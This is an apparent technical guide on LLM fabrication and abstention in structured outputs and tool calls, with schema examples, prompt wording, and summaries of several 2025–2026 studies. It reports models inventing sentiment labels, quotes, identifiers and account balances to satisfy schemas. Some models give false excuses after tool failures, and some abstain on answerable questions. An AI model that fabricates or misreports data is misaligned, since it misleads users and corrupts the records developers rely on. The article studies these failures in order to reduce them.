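In free text, GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 39 of 40 trials, and with a fallback it abstained every time. With required fields and no fallback, it filled in the form in all 40 trials, reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given.

The other rows give less support to Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination. Most of the open-weight models already fabricated in 82% or more of their free-text answers, so the schema could not raise the rate much. Sonnet fabricated slightly more often in prose than in JSON. Apart from GPT-5.5, only Gemma 4 e4B fabricated much more often with required fields than in free text, a rise of 35 points.

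In the last column, the sentiment list had no fallback, so every answer that fitted the schema counted as a fabrication, and a model could avoid one only by breaking the schema. A score of 100% therefore means that the model followed the schema every time. Developers still need to know this score, because the fabricated values end up in the database.

As the last two columns show, adding a fallback removed all of GPT-5.5's fabrications and 40% of Gemma 4 26B's, but had little effect on the other open-weight models or Sonnet. Haiku did worse with a fallback. It refused the form in all 40 trials without one, but invented an answer in 58% of trials with one. This may be because a form without a fallback makes the missing evidence obvious, while a form with one looks routine, but that is a guess. Haiku's result is still a good reason to test a fallback on the model that will use it.

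No one appears to have published a replication on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Many extraction benchmarks, such as *LLMStructBench* (2026), can't show how these models handle missing answers, because their inputs always contain the answer. PhantomFill uses only synthetic items in English, and Usman reached the GPT and Claude models through their vendors' coding tools, which may add hidden system prompts. Usman argues that such prompts would shrink the effect, but they could just as easily make a model more likely to complete the form.

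### Why the closed list got a guess and the quote field got a disclaimer

Usman's second set of inputs is close to the ticket example. It has 20 support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of previous contacts, but where the customer's words should be, each ticket says "call audio not transcribed." GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing in free text or with a fallback, and fabricated in all 20 trials with required fields only. An answer counted if any one field was invented, and the separate fields came out very differently:

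| Field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| `customer_sentiment` | closed list | 20 of 20 |
| `main_complaints` | array with a minimum count | 3 of 20 |
| `representative_quote` | text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the quote field, which was valid because a text field accepts any string. Another field accepted only labels from a closed list, and there GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three previous contacts. That's a sensible guess about someone on a fourth call, but in the database it looks the same as a label based on a transcript.

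In the masking example from the first section, a text field would likewise have let the model write "there is no evidence".

Usman says that neither closed lists nor arrays with a minimum count have room for a disclaimer. The ticket results don't really support this for arrays, because an array of strings can hold a disclaimer as one of its items, and GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of 20 trials. But it did invent themes for the social posts, so arrays aren't safe either (the section on minimum counts covers padding).

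A disclaimer in a text field is honest but hard for a program to handle. Code that checks for `null` will find a string, and a dashboard may then display "no quote available" as the customer's own words.

Text fields give much less protection when the value is an identifier. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory analytics system in which Qwen3-32B called twelve tools whose parameters accepted any string. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the model made up a plausible identifier, the query returned no rows, and the model reported that quality was excellent. Across 72 tool calls, it fabricated 43% of the identifiers. A closed list of real identifiers would have blocked those, though the model could still have picked the wrong one.

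### A fallback under constrained decoding

In the main test, a model could avoid the schema by answering in prose. Usman prevented this by running five open-weight models on the social posts with constrained decoding. The models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials with no fallback, and all five fabricated in 100% when they had a fallback that the decoder allowed.

They did use the fallback occasionally, but only for `controversy_level`, a field that doesn't affect the fabrication score. Qwen2.5 7B used it there 9 times and Llama 3.1 8B 3 times. No model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. (The text of the paper counts 203 such trials, while its table adds up to 200.)

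All five models had fabricated in at least 82% of their free-text answers, so they mostly didn't treat missing replies as a reason to abstain. This explains why they didn't use the fallback more simply than Usman's conclusion that they notice it but decline to use it when that would mean not giving an answer. Constrained decoding can keep a fallback available, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to choose it over the other labels.

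The test also left out the models for which the answer matters most. Gemma 4 26B, the only open-weight model that often used the fallback, was too large for Usman's hardware. Gemma 4 e4B returned empty output in 35 of 40 trials and did the same on posts with visible replies, so Usman blamed the decoder and excluded it. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models weren't part of this test. GPT-5.5 would probably use an enforced fallback, since it used the prompted one every time, but PhantomFill doesn't test this.

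### Telling the model not to infer

Developers often try to prevent fabrication by adding an instruction to the prompt. Usman used a system instruction to tell the model not to infer sentiment and to state when it had no reaction data. This cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in free-text responses on an earlier version of the task.

With required fields only, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models). Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned `null` in every field. Opus rarely fabricated with or without the instruction.

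Each model had only 10 trials with the instruction. A model that fabricated an answer in all 10 could still have a true fabrication rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction may have helped slightly without the results showing it. Phi-4's nulls broke the schema, so constrained decoding would have blocked them.

The instruction and the schema contradict each other here. One tells the model to say that the data is missing, and the other gives it a sentiment field with no way to say so. A developer who adds a rule like this to the prompt should also add a value to the schema that lets the model follow it. (The next section covers how to word that value, and how to keep models from overusing it.)

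### What a refusal costs, and a version that a program can read

Haiku's 0% on the social posts came entirely from refusing. In all 40 trials it explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly, and Opus did the same in 39 of 53. On the tickets, Haiku and Sonnet each refused in all 20 trials. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the models weren't simply being cautious.

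A person would find such a refusal helpful, but a program that expects JSON gets a parsing error, which may look the same as an outage in the logs. If the program retries automatically, it may keep resending the request until the model invents an answer. Under constrained decoding, the model can't write a prose refusal at all, so Haiku's 0% can't be relied on there.

The results also depend on how a study counts refusals. PhantomFill counts them as answers without fabrication and reports the format violations separately. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark for product information, excludes outputs that break the schema from its hallucination rate. Under that rule, Haiku would have no rate.

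On the tickets, Opus found a better way to refuse. It returned JSON, but with fields of its own design:

```json
{"status": "insufficient_data", "reason": "No transcript of the call"}
```

(The wording of the reason is only an illustration.) Usman calls this a structured refusal. A program can parse it and send the ticket and the reason to a person. But it doesn't match the developer's schema, so a validator would reject it and constrained decoding would keep the model from producing it.

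The solution is to make the refusal part of the schema. A reply in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests this to a user whose invoice extractor had returned made-up values for an empty input. (The user saw this with GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's playground but couldn't reproduce it through the API.) The JSON Schema keyword for it is `anyOf`, which lets a value match any one of several schemas. OpenAI doesn't allow `anyOf` at the top level, so it has to go inside a field:

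```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["insufficient_data"]},
            "reason": {"type": "string"}
          },
          "required": ["status", "reason"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
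          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["complete"]},
            "sentiment": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["negative", "neutral", "positive"]
            },
            "customer_quote": {"type": "string"}
          },
          "required": ["status", "sentiment", "customer_quote"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
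    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `status` field comes first in both branches, so the model settles whether it has enough information before it fills in anything else.

A structured refusal returns none of the record's fields, so it suits a ticket with no transcript. If a ticket shows the customer's mood but has nothing worth quoting, a fallback in the quote field is enough, and a refusal would needlessly lose the mood. PhantomFill didn't test a schema with a refusal branch, and the small models that ignored an ordinary fallback may well ignore a refusal branch too.

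### Tool calls with a missing argument

A function's arguments are also fields, and the user may not have supplied all of them. Unlike with other fields, the model can usually ask for a missing value. Inventing one can also do more damage, because the program acts on it. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The model assumed Apple and added AAPL. When the user then said "Zeta Corp", the model added that without removing Apple.

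In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ask a question when the user leaves out a required argument. They used 200 conversations from a standard tool-calling benchmark in which the user supplies the missing argument a turn later. The table shows how often some of the 26 models asked a question at any point, and how often they passed the benchmark's own grading.

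| Model | Asked (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5 | 74.5 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5 | 22.0 |

The xLAM and Hammer models are specially trained for tool calls. xLAM-2-70b got the best grade of all the open-weight models even though it rarely asked for missing values, because the grader doesn't check the turn in which the model should have asked. The model can call the tool with a made-up value such as "my_token", receive the real one in the next turn, and still finish in the right state. At least 66% of xLAM-2-70b's conversations passed without the model asking a question. A developer who picks a model by its tool-calling score could therefore pick one that makes up missing values instead of asking for them.

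Subtracting the first column from 100% doesn't give the fabrication rate, because a model that doesn't ask may have looked the value up with another tool or stopped. The column also overstates how often models ask at the right time, since it includes questions asked in any turn. When Zhao and colleagues counted only questions asked in the right turn, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 84% to 66%.

How often a model asks also depends on the setting. In these conversations, GPT-5.4 asked less than half as often as the older GPT-5. On a second benchmark, with airline and retail customers, both models asked in all 36 tasks that called for it.

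A model that asks for missing information more often can still make the calls it should. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) tested six models on 34 requests with a missing argument, and they handled between 50% and 91% correctly. One Gemma model scored 91% on these requests but only 71% on those that required a value from earlier in the conversation. Another model scored 91% and 95%, respectively.

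According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Opus is much more likely than Sonnet to notice a missing argument and ask for it. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without giving a place, Claude might look up the weather in New York. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Define tools* warned that Haiku may infer missing arguments, yet Haiku 4.5 refused every form in PhantomFill that had no fallback. A model's behavior on forms apparently doesn't predict its behavior on tool calls.

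Some settings prevent a model from asking for missing information. The current version of *Define tools* explains that when a developer forces Claude to call a tool, Claude produces no text or thinking before the call. Several of the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject forced calls with an error. For Gemini, `ANY` mode always produces a call, while `AUTO` mode also allows a reply in prose, according to Google Cloud's *Function calling reference*.

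Strict schemas can also hide missing information. Without strict mode, Claude may leave out a required argument, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*. A program can detect the omission and ask the user for the value. Strict mode ensures that the argument is present even if the user never supplied it.

A simple measure is to tell the model in the system message to ask for missing values. OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* uses the sentence "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions", and in its weather example the model then asks for the missing details. The same example allows the model to infer the temperature unit from the location. Marking which arguments the model may infer helps, because otherwise it could ask about all of them.

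A program can also check whether a value in a tool call appeared anywhere in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues tested this on six models in conversations with a missing argument or a missing tool. When they replaced a flagged call with a fixed message that the model couldn't proceed yet, the pass rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and never fell. When they told the model to try again without calling a tool, the pass rate fell in 11 of 12, largely because the check often flagged calls in turns where the model should have made a call. The fixed message worked better partly because they used it only in the turn where the benchmark had removed the argument or tool. A live system wouldn't know which turn that was, so its false alarms could do more harm than the check prevents.

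### Whether training explains the difference

Usman's explanation for PhantomFill is that labs train models to follow formats as a hard rule and to abstain only as a soft preference, so they follow the format when the two conflict. GPT-5.5's behavior fits this well, since it abstained whenever the format allowed it and filled in the form otherwise.

Usman concludes that training matters and size doesn't, based mainly on how three Claude models handled the social posts. Haiku refused to fill in the required fields, Sonnet filled them in, and Opus mostly refused. But Anthropic doesn't disclose the models' sizes, and the models presumably differ in both size and training, so comparing the three can't separate the two causes.

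Sonnet's results also fit poorly with the idea that format overrides abstention. It invented the crowd's reaction in 98% of its free-text answers, so it hardly ever abstained even without a required format. On the tickets it invented nothing in any format, and it refused to fill in the required fields in all 20 trials. If it simply put format first, it would have filled those in as well. Usman suggests that safety training may treat inventing one customer's words as worse than characterizing a crowd, but adds that the request for a word-for-word quote makes the missing evidence harder to overlook. Under either explanation, a low fabrication rate on one schema is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

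Zhao and colleagues' results are better evidence on the effect of model size, because the sizes of many of their models are public. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters asked for the missing argument in 78.5% to 84% of conversations. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Hammer to 84% for Qwen3. Size has some effect, since the smallest Qwen3 model asked in only 57% of conversations, but model family matters more.

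The models that produced the fewest clarifying questions were mostly specialized tool-calling models. This pattern would be expected if heavy training on producing valid calls makes such questions less likely, so it makes Usman's explanation more plausible. It doesn't prove the explanation, because Zhao and colleagues compared finished models and can't tell which part of the training made the difference.

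### What to do for each type of field

For every required field, it helps to ask what the model should return when the input doesn't contain the information. If the schema doesn't allow a suitable value, it needs to change.

| Field | When the information may be missing |
|---|---|
| Closed list | Add a fallback label such as `insufficient_evidence` |
| Quote, name or description | Allow `null` |
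| Number or date | Allow `null`, because a default such as 0 looks like real data |
| Identifier | Use a closed list of real identifiers plus a fallback label |
| Array | Allow it to be empty |
| Detail that few inputs contain | Make the field optional |
| Whole record | Add a structured refusal |
| Tool argument | Let the model reply in prose, and tell it to ask |

Closed lists come first because they leave no room for a disclaimer. For the ticket schema, the three fields become:

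```json
"sentiment": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["negative", "neutral", "positive", "insufficient_evidence"]
},
"complaints": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
"customer_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

The choice between an optional field and `null` is mostly practical. The vendor dottxt (.txt) recommends requiring a small core of fields and making the rest optional, so that they are left out when the data is missing. OpenAI's strict mode offers only the `null` option. A program can usually treat the two alike. *ExtractBench* (2026), for example, gives an omitted field and a correct `null` the same credit.

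A field can stay required without a fallback if every input is certain to contain the value. Order numbers might qualify, but it's worth checking some real tickets first.

None of this helps much with a model that ignores fallbacks, as most of the small open-weight models did. For such a model, it is better to check for missing input in ordinary code first. If a ticket has no transcript or a post has no reply text, the program can record the answer as missing without calling the model.

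## Writing a fallback for missing information

A fallback prevents some fabrications, but it also lets the model skip questions it could have answered. Whether to add one depends on how much harm a wrong value does compared with a missing one.

### When a guess is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the average value of answering is

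$$p - (1 - p)\,c$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If $c$ is 1, the model should answer whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If $c$ is 3, the answer should be more than 75% likely to be right, and if $c$ is 19, more than 95%. At the help desk, a wrong sentiment label in a monthly chart probably does little harm, so a weak guess is fine. A wrong order number could send a refund to the wrong customer, so the model should give one only when it is almost certain to be right.

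The same rule can be written in different ways. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the threshold first instead of the penalty. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85, and abstaining earns nothing. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) has no penalty. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

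### What a fallback does to 1,000 records

A developer rarely knows the model's chance of being right on a single record, but can compare two schemas over a whole batch. Suppose 1,000 tickets go through a field for the delivery date, and 200 of them don't give one. The numbers here are invented, with these assumptions:

- When the ticket gives a date and the model answers, it is right 95% of the time.
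- Without a fallback, the model invents a date for every ticket that lacks one.
- With a fallback, the model uses it on 90% of the tickets that lack a date and, by mistake, on 10% of those that have one.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field, no fallback | 760 | 240 | 0 |
| Field with a fallback | 684 | 56 | 260 |

In the first row, the model gets 760 of the 800 available dates right and 40 wrong, and invents the other 200. In the second, it answers 720 of the 800, getting 684 right and 36 wrong, and invents 20.

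The fallback loses 76 right answers and avoids 184 wrong ones, so it is better when $184c > 76$, or $c$ is above about 0.41. The decision rule gives the same threshold, because the model would have got 76 of the 260 tickets it abstained on right (29%) if forced to answer, and $c/(1+c)$ reaches 29% when $c$ is about 0.41.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

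| Change to the example | The fallback wins when $c$ is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Only 20 tickets lack a date, not 200 | 4.1 |
| The model uses the fallback on 30% of the tickets that have a date | 1.2 |
| The model uses the fallback on only 10% of the tickets that lack one | 3.2 |
| The 80 mistaken abstentions include all 40 dates it would have got wrong | 0.18 |

The second row matters most in practice. If nearly every ticket has a date, even a modest rate of over-abstention means the fallback replaces more right answers than wrong ones. It is then worth using only if a wrong date does much more harm than a missing one.

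Abstentions don't have to score 0. *ExtractBench* counts a `null` for a truly blank field as correct. Under that rule, the schema with a fallback would get 864 right instead of 684, and it would score better however heavily errors were penalized. This rule makes sense if the business can use the fact that a date is missing, for example by asking the customer for it. A different benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, distinguishes omissions, which lose information that was in the source, from hallucinations, which put false information into the database. Developers should count them separately too, because they are rarely equally harmful.

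### Telling the model what an error costs

The next step is to put the rule in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses several wordings, including one that gives 1 point for a correct answer, -3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know".

Models don't seem to use a stated penalty for wrong answers to decide when to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty step by step. The models' stated confidence stayed flat, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models also failed to abstain when their confidence fell below the threshold for answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when penalties are stated in the prompt. Even a model that followed the scoring rule would need a good estimate of its own accuracy, which the rule can't supply.

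Warnings can still change how often models abstain. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered questions about images and documents so that about half had no answer. The models were free to abstain in both versions of the prompt, but only one spelled out consequences for wrong answers. All figures are percentages:

| Model and material | Abstained when it should: no warning | With warning | Right on answerable questions: no warning | With warning |
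|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, images | 1.2 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5, images | 4.9 | 37.2 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0 | 53.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 |

That is a large gain for a small loss of accuracy. Unlike the plain prompt, the warning also drew attention to abstention, so the threat itself may not have caused the gain. These results are compatible with the "penalty-blind" ones if a warning makes models more cautious in general. A developer can try a warning, but shouldn't expect to set the threshold by changing the penalty from 3 to 9.

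### Naming the failure

A more specific instruction worked much better in a test of failed tool calls. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, then returned a result without it. The system prompt told the model to base its answer on the value from the tool. A reply counted as dishonest if it gave a value that the result didn't support or declined with a false excuse, such as having no access to account balances. Over 688 requests, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, and nearly all of those gave an unsupported value.

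The rate depended on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|
| `status: error` (server error or timeout) | 0.0 |
| `status: ok`, cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| `status: ok`, no data | 8.1 |
| `status: ok`, needed field missing | 14.0 |
| `status: ok`, outdated or unavailable value | 18.6 |
| `status: ok`, garbled text such as `#Zx!!` | 23.3 |
| `status: ok`, `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 45.3 |

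When the tool returned an error, the model always reported the error honestly. The failures occurred when the tool reported success despite a problem, which the model had to detect itself.

For the 45.3% figure, Sethi and colleagues counted a reply as dishonest if it invented a balance or repeated the unusable text, as in "The balance is [REDACTED]." A person would understand that reply, but a program might store "[REDACTED]" as the balance.

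The help-desk ticket is the same kind of silent failure, because the software dropped the photo without noting this in the model's input. If the software can detect that it removed an attachment, it can add a line such as "Attachment: not available" to the input. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning silent tool failures into explicit errors in this way, but they haven't tested it.

They did test three changes to the prompt:

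| Change | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10 |
| Add an instruction to check the result | 6.54 |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check the result | 4.51 |
| Require a status line before the answer | 0.87 |

The last change required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, then answer on the next line. The instruction also listed what counted as a failure, including an error, a null, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. It runs to several lines, though Sethi and colleagues call it a single sentence. Of 688 replies, the change made 92 better and one worse.

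The improvement was smaller with the ready-made prompts of three agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building systems around tool calls. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'.

A program can also read the status line. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the reply was honest more than 99% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in 46% to 49% of replies, so the program should treat a missing line as a failure.

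Every tool result in the study was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have got a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often the status line would make a model reject good data.

### Why a named state may work better than general caution

A named failure state gives the model an acceptable output when there is no value. An instruction to be careful covers what to avoid but not what to write instead, as in PhantomFill when the schema had no fallback.

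Putting the line before the value probably helps too, because the model has to classify the tool result first. Once it has written `FAILED`, an invented balance would contradict the text just before it. The model is in effect writing the error message that the tool left out, and it handles explicit errors well.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The successful instruction named a state, listed the failures and put the decision first, but Sethi and colleagues didn't test these parts separately.

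Another study, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), gives some support for providing a fallback. It measured how well 20 models from 2024 and 2025 recognize questions that have no definite answer. It also tested a long system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, ask for clarification if the question was unclear, and choose from a list of options only if there was enough information. With this prompt, models abstained more often when they should, with no significant rise in mistaken abstentions. The prompt also gave models something to write instead of an answer, though it didn't require a status line.

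### When the fallback gets used too much

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) describes the opposite problem. The researchers gave three models 1,000 logic questions from two test sets, FLD and FOLIO. Each question listed facts and a conclusion that was either true or false, so every question had an answer. They then asked the same questions with "unknown" as a third option.

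| Model and test | Right without the option (%) | Right with it (%) | Chose the option (%) | Right when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 93 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88 |
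| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 94 |

The last column is derived from the two before it. On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, and the models chose the new option 34.5% of the time. On four-option questions about science, medicine, logic and general knowledge, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the random word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 points. One response read, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, and that models have learned to imitate the look of abstention as well as to express real doubt.

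The random-word test changed only the name of the third option. The prompt still asked whether the conclusion was true, false "or undetermined", so a model that judged a conclusion undetermined had just one sensible option to choose, however odd its name. The test therefore shows only that the option's name hardly matters. Synonyms such as "Indeterminate" made no significant difference either, and moving the option to first or second place changed its use by at most 4.1 points.

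The prompts also make it harder to compare true/false questions with four-option ones. The team added the option to both types, but reworded only the true/false questions to mention "undetermined". Some of the difference in results may come from that wording.

The exact numbers may not apply to the public services. Ling and colleagues used a partner company's private installation of the three models, and they report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

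### Were those abstentions mistakes?

When accuracy is the measure, an abstention counts as an error, which is fair only if the two do equal harm. To find out what the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues made them choose between true and false on the questions where they had abstained. The models got about 66% right.

Under the decision rule, a model with a 66% chance of being right should answer only if $c$ is below 0.66/0.34, or about 2. If a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the models would have done better to abstain on this whole group of questions than to answer them all.

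The 66% figure is probably too high, because the follow-up message said that the question could be reasoned out and told the model to take more care, which revealed that an answer exists. The original runs suggest a lower figure. Adding the option to abstain turned 34.5% of the answers into abstentions but lowered accuracy by only 19.8 points, so the models had been right on roughly 57% of those questions without it, assuming that the option didn't change their other answers. At 57%, abstaining is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

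Random guessing would get half of these questions right, so 66% accuracy overstates how much the model knows. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, it knows 32% of the answers and guesses the other 68%, getting half of those right (32 + 34 = 66). Ling and colleagues make the same calculation. By this estimate, the model knew the answer in about a third of the cases where it abstained and would have guessed in the rest.

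GPT-5.4-nano lost 38.7 points on FLD, the largest drop in the table, but its abstentions discarded very little knowledge. When it had to choose answers to the questions it had skipped, it got only 52.5% right, which is no better than chance.

The models chose "unknown" 85.1% of the time on a separate set of questions where it was the correct answer, compared with 34.5% on the questions that had an answer. Adding the option also made the answers they did give more reliable in all six cases, as the last column of the table shows.

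Abstaining too often is still a problem when errors do little harm, as with the monthly sentiment chart. The program can then resend the records the model abstained on, without the fallback, and store the results as guesses. Repeating the same prompt is less likely to help, because the models abstained on all three repeats for 66% of the questions they had skipped.

### Why models ignore a fallback in one study and overuse it in another

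In PhantomFill, most of the small open-weight models ignored a fallback when the replies were missing. In Ling and colleagues' study, models used a fallback on a third of the questions that had answers. The difference probably comes as much from the tasks as from the models.

In logic problems, "undetermined" is an ordinary answer, so a model that looks for a proof and doesn't find one can easily decide that the facts don't settle the matter. The models Ling and colleagues tested did abstain more on problems that needed more steps. When asked why, they attributed this to the question rather than their own ability 94.6% to 100% of the time. Describing the reaction to a social media post is different because a model can write a plausible summary without getting stuck.

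Models seem to respond to signs that a question has no answer, and those signs can mislead in both directions. Madhusudhan and colleagues' results show how much the signs matter. With the warning in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on these shares of the unanswerable questions:

| What made the question unanswerable | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|
| Document: evidence removed | 86.4 |
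| Document: evidence corrupted | 71.4 |
| Document: contradictory information added | 37.6 |
| Image: question rewritten to need unavailable information | 78.5 |
| Image: part of the picture masked or cropped | 26.2 |

The model did well when information was plainly missing, and fairly well when the evidence in a document was corrupted. When a document contradicted itself or part of a picture was hidden, it usually gave an answer. *AbstentionBench* found similar variation in older models, which almost always abstained on one set of questions with unknowable answers and almost never on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

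A fallback that works for missing delivery dates may fail when a customer's ticket gives two different dates, because models are less likely to treat a contradiction as missing information. A developer who wants the model to abstain on contradictions should say so in the prompt.

The mistakes a study can reveal also depend on its test inputs. Abstaining was always right in PhantomFill's fabrication tests because none of the inputs had an answer. In Ling and colleagues' main test, every question had an answer, so abstaining could only lower the accuracy score. A developer's test set needs both kinds of record because the 1,000-record calculation depends on both rates.

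### Training a model to abstain

Ordinary training for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The abstention rate on these questions fell from 66% to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill and from 71% to 43% for s1.1. Some of the reasoning expressed doubt but still ended in a confident answer. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may behave differently, but a developer who turns on a thinking mode to raise accuracy should check whether the model still uses the fallback.

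In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to abstain. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. On unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for "I don't know".

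That last penalty controls over-abstention:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Abstained on answerable questions (%) | Right on answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Trained, no penalty | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Trained, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9 | 22.8 | 57.1 |
| Trained, penalty of 1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of answerable questions. With it, the model abstained seven times as often as before on unanswerable questions but hardly more often on answerable ones.

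Liang and colleagues say that this preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. A version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more, but it abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions and fabricated many answers.

Prompting works well for a method that needs no training, but it only partly teaches a model when to abstain. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones.

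*Honesty over Accuracy* put the decision rule into the training reward, which was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a chosen penalty for a wrong answer. Different penalties produced models with different levels of caution. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adjust to whatever penalty it was given, so a developer would have to choose the penalty before training.

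### Wording to try

Some instructions for missing values do more harm than giving the model no instruction. The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells the model to use the schema's default when it can't find the value for a required field. If there is no default, the model should pick the first label in a closed list or write `#` in a text field. This keeps the output valid, but for the help-desk ticket it would record "negative" because that label comes first. A program can at least recognize `#` as a placeholder.

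A better fallback says why the value is missing, because each reason calls for a different response:

- `not_stated`: the input is readable but doesn't give the information. Someone can ask the customer.
- `unreadable`: the information is in a missing attachment, a redacted passage or garbled text. Someone can look for the original.
- `not_applicable`: the field doesn't apply, such as a complaint field on a thank-you note. Nobody needs to do anything.

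In the schema, the status goes before the value, for the same reason that reasoning goes before an answer:

```json
"customer_quote": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["found", "not_stated", "unreadable", "not_applicable"]
    },
    "value": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["status", "value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
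}
```

The prompt then explains when each status applies:

```text
Choose the status before you write the value.
found: the ticket gives the information, directly or by clear implication.
not_stated: the ticket is readable but does not give the information.
unreadable: the information is in a missing attachment, a redacted
  passage or garbled text.
not_applicable: the field does not apply to this ticket.
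If the status is not "found", set the value to null.
Do not use a missing status just because the answer takes some work.
```

For the ticket with no photo, the right output is `unreadable` and `null`, since the customer put the problem in the attachment.

The last line of the prompt is meant to keep the model from abstaining too often. For a quote or an identifier, "by clear implication" should be removed, because the model should copy those exactly. If the tickets often contradict themselves, `conflicting` would be a useful fifth status.

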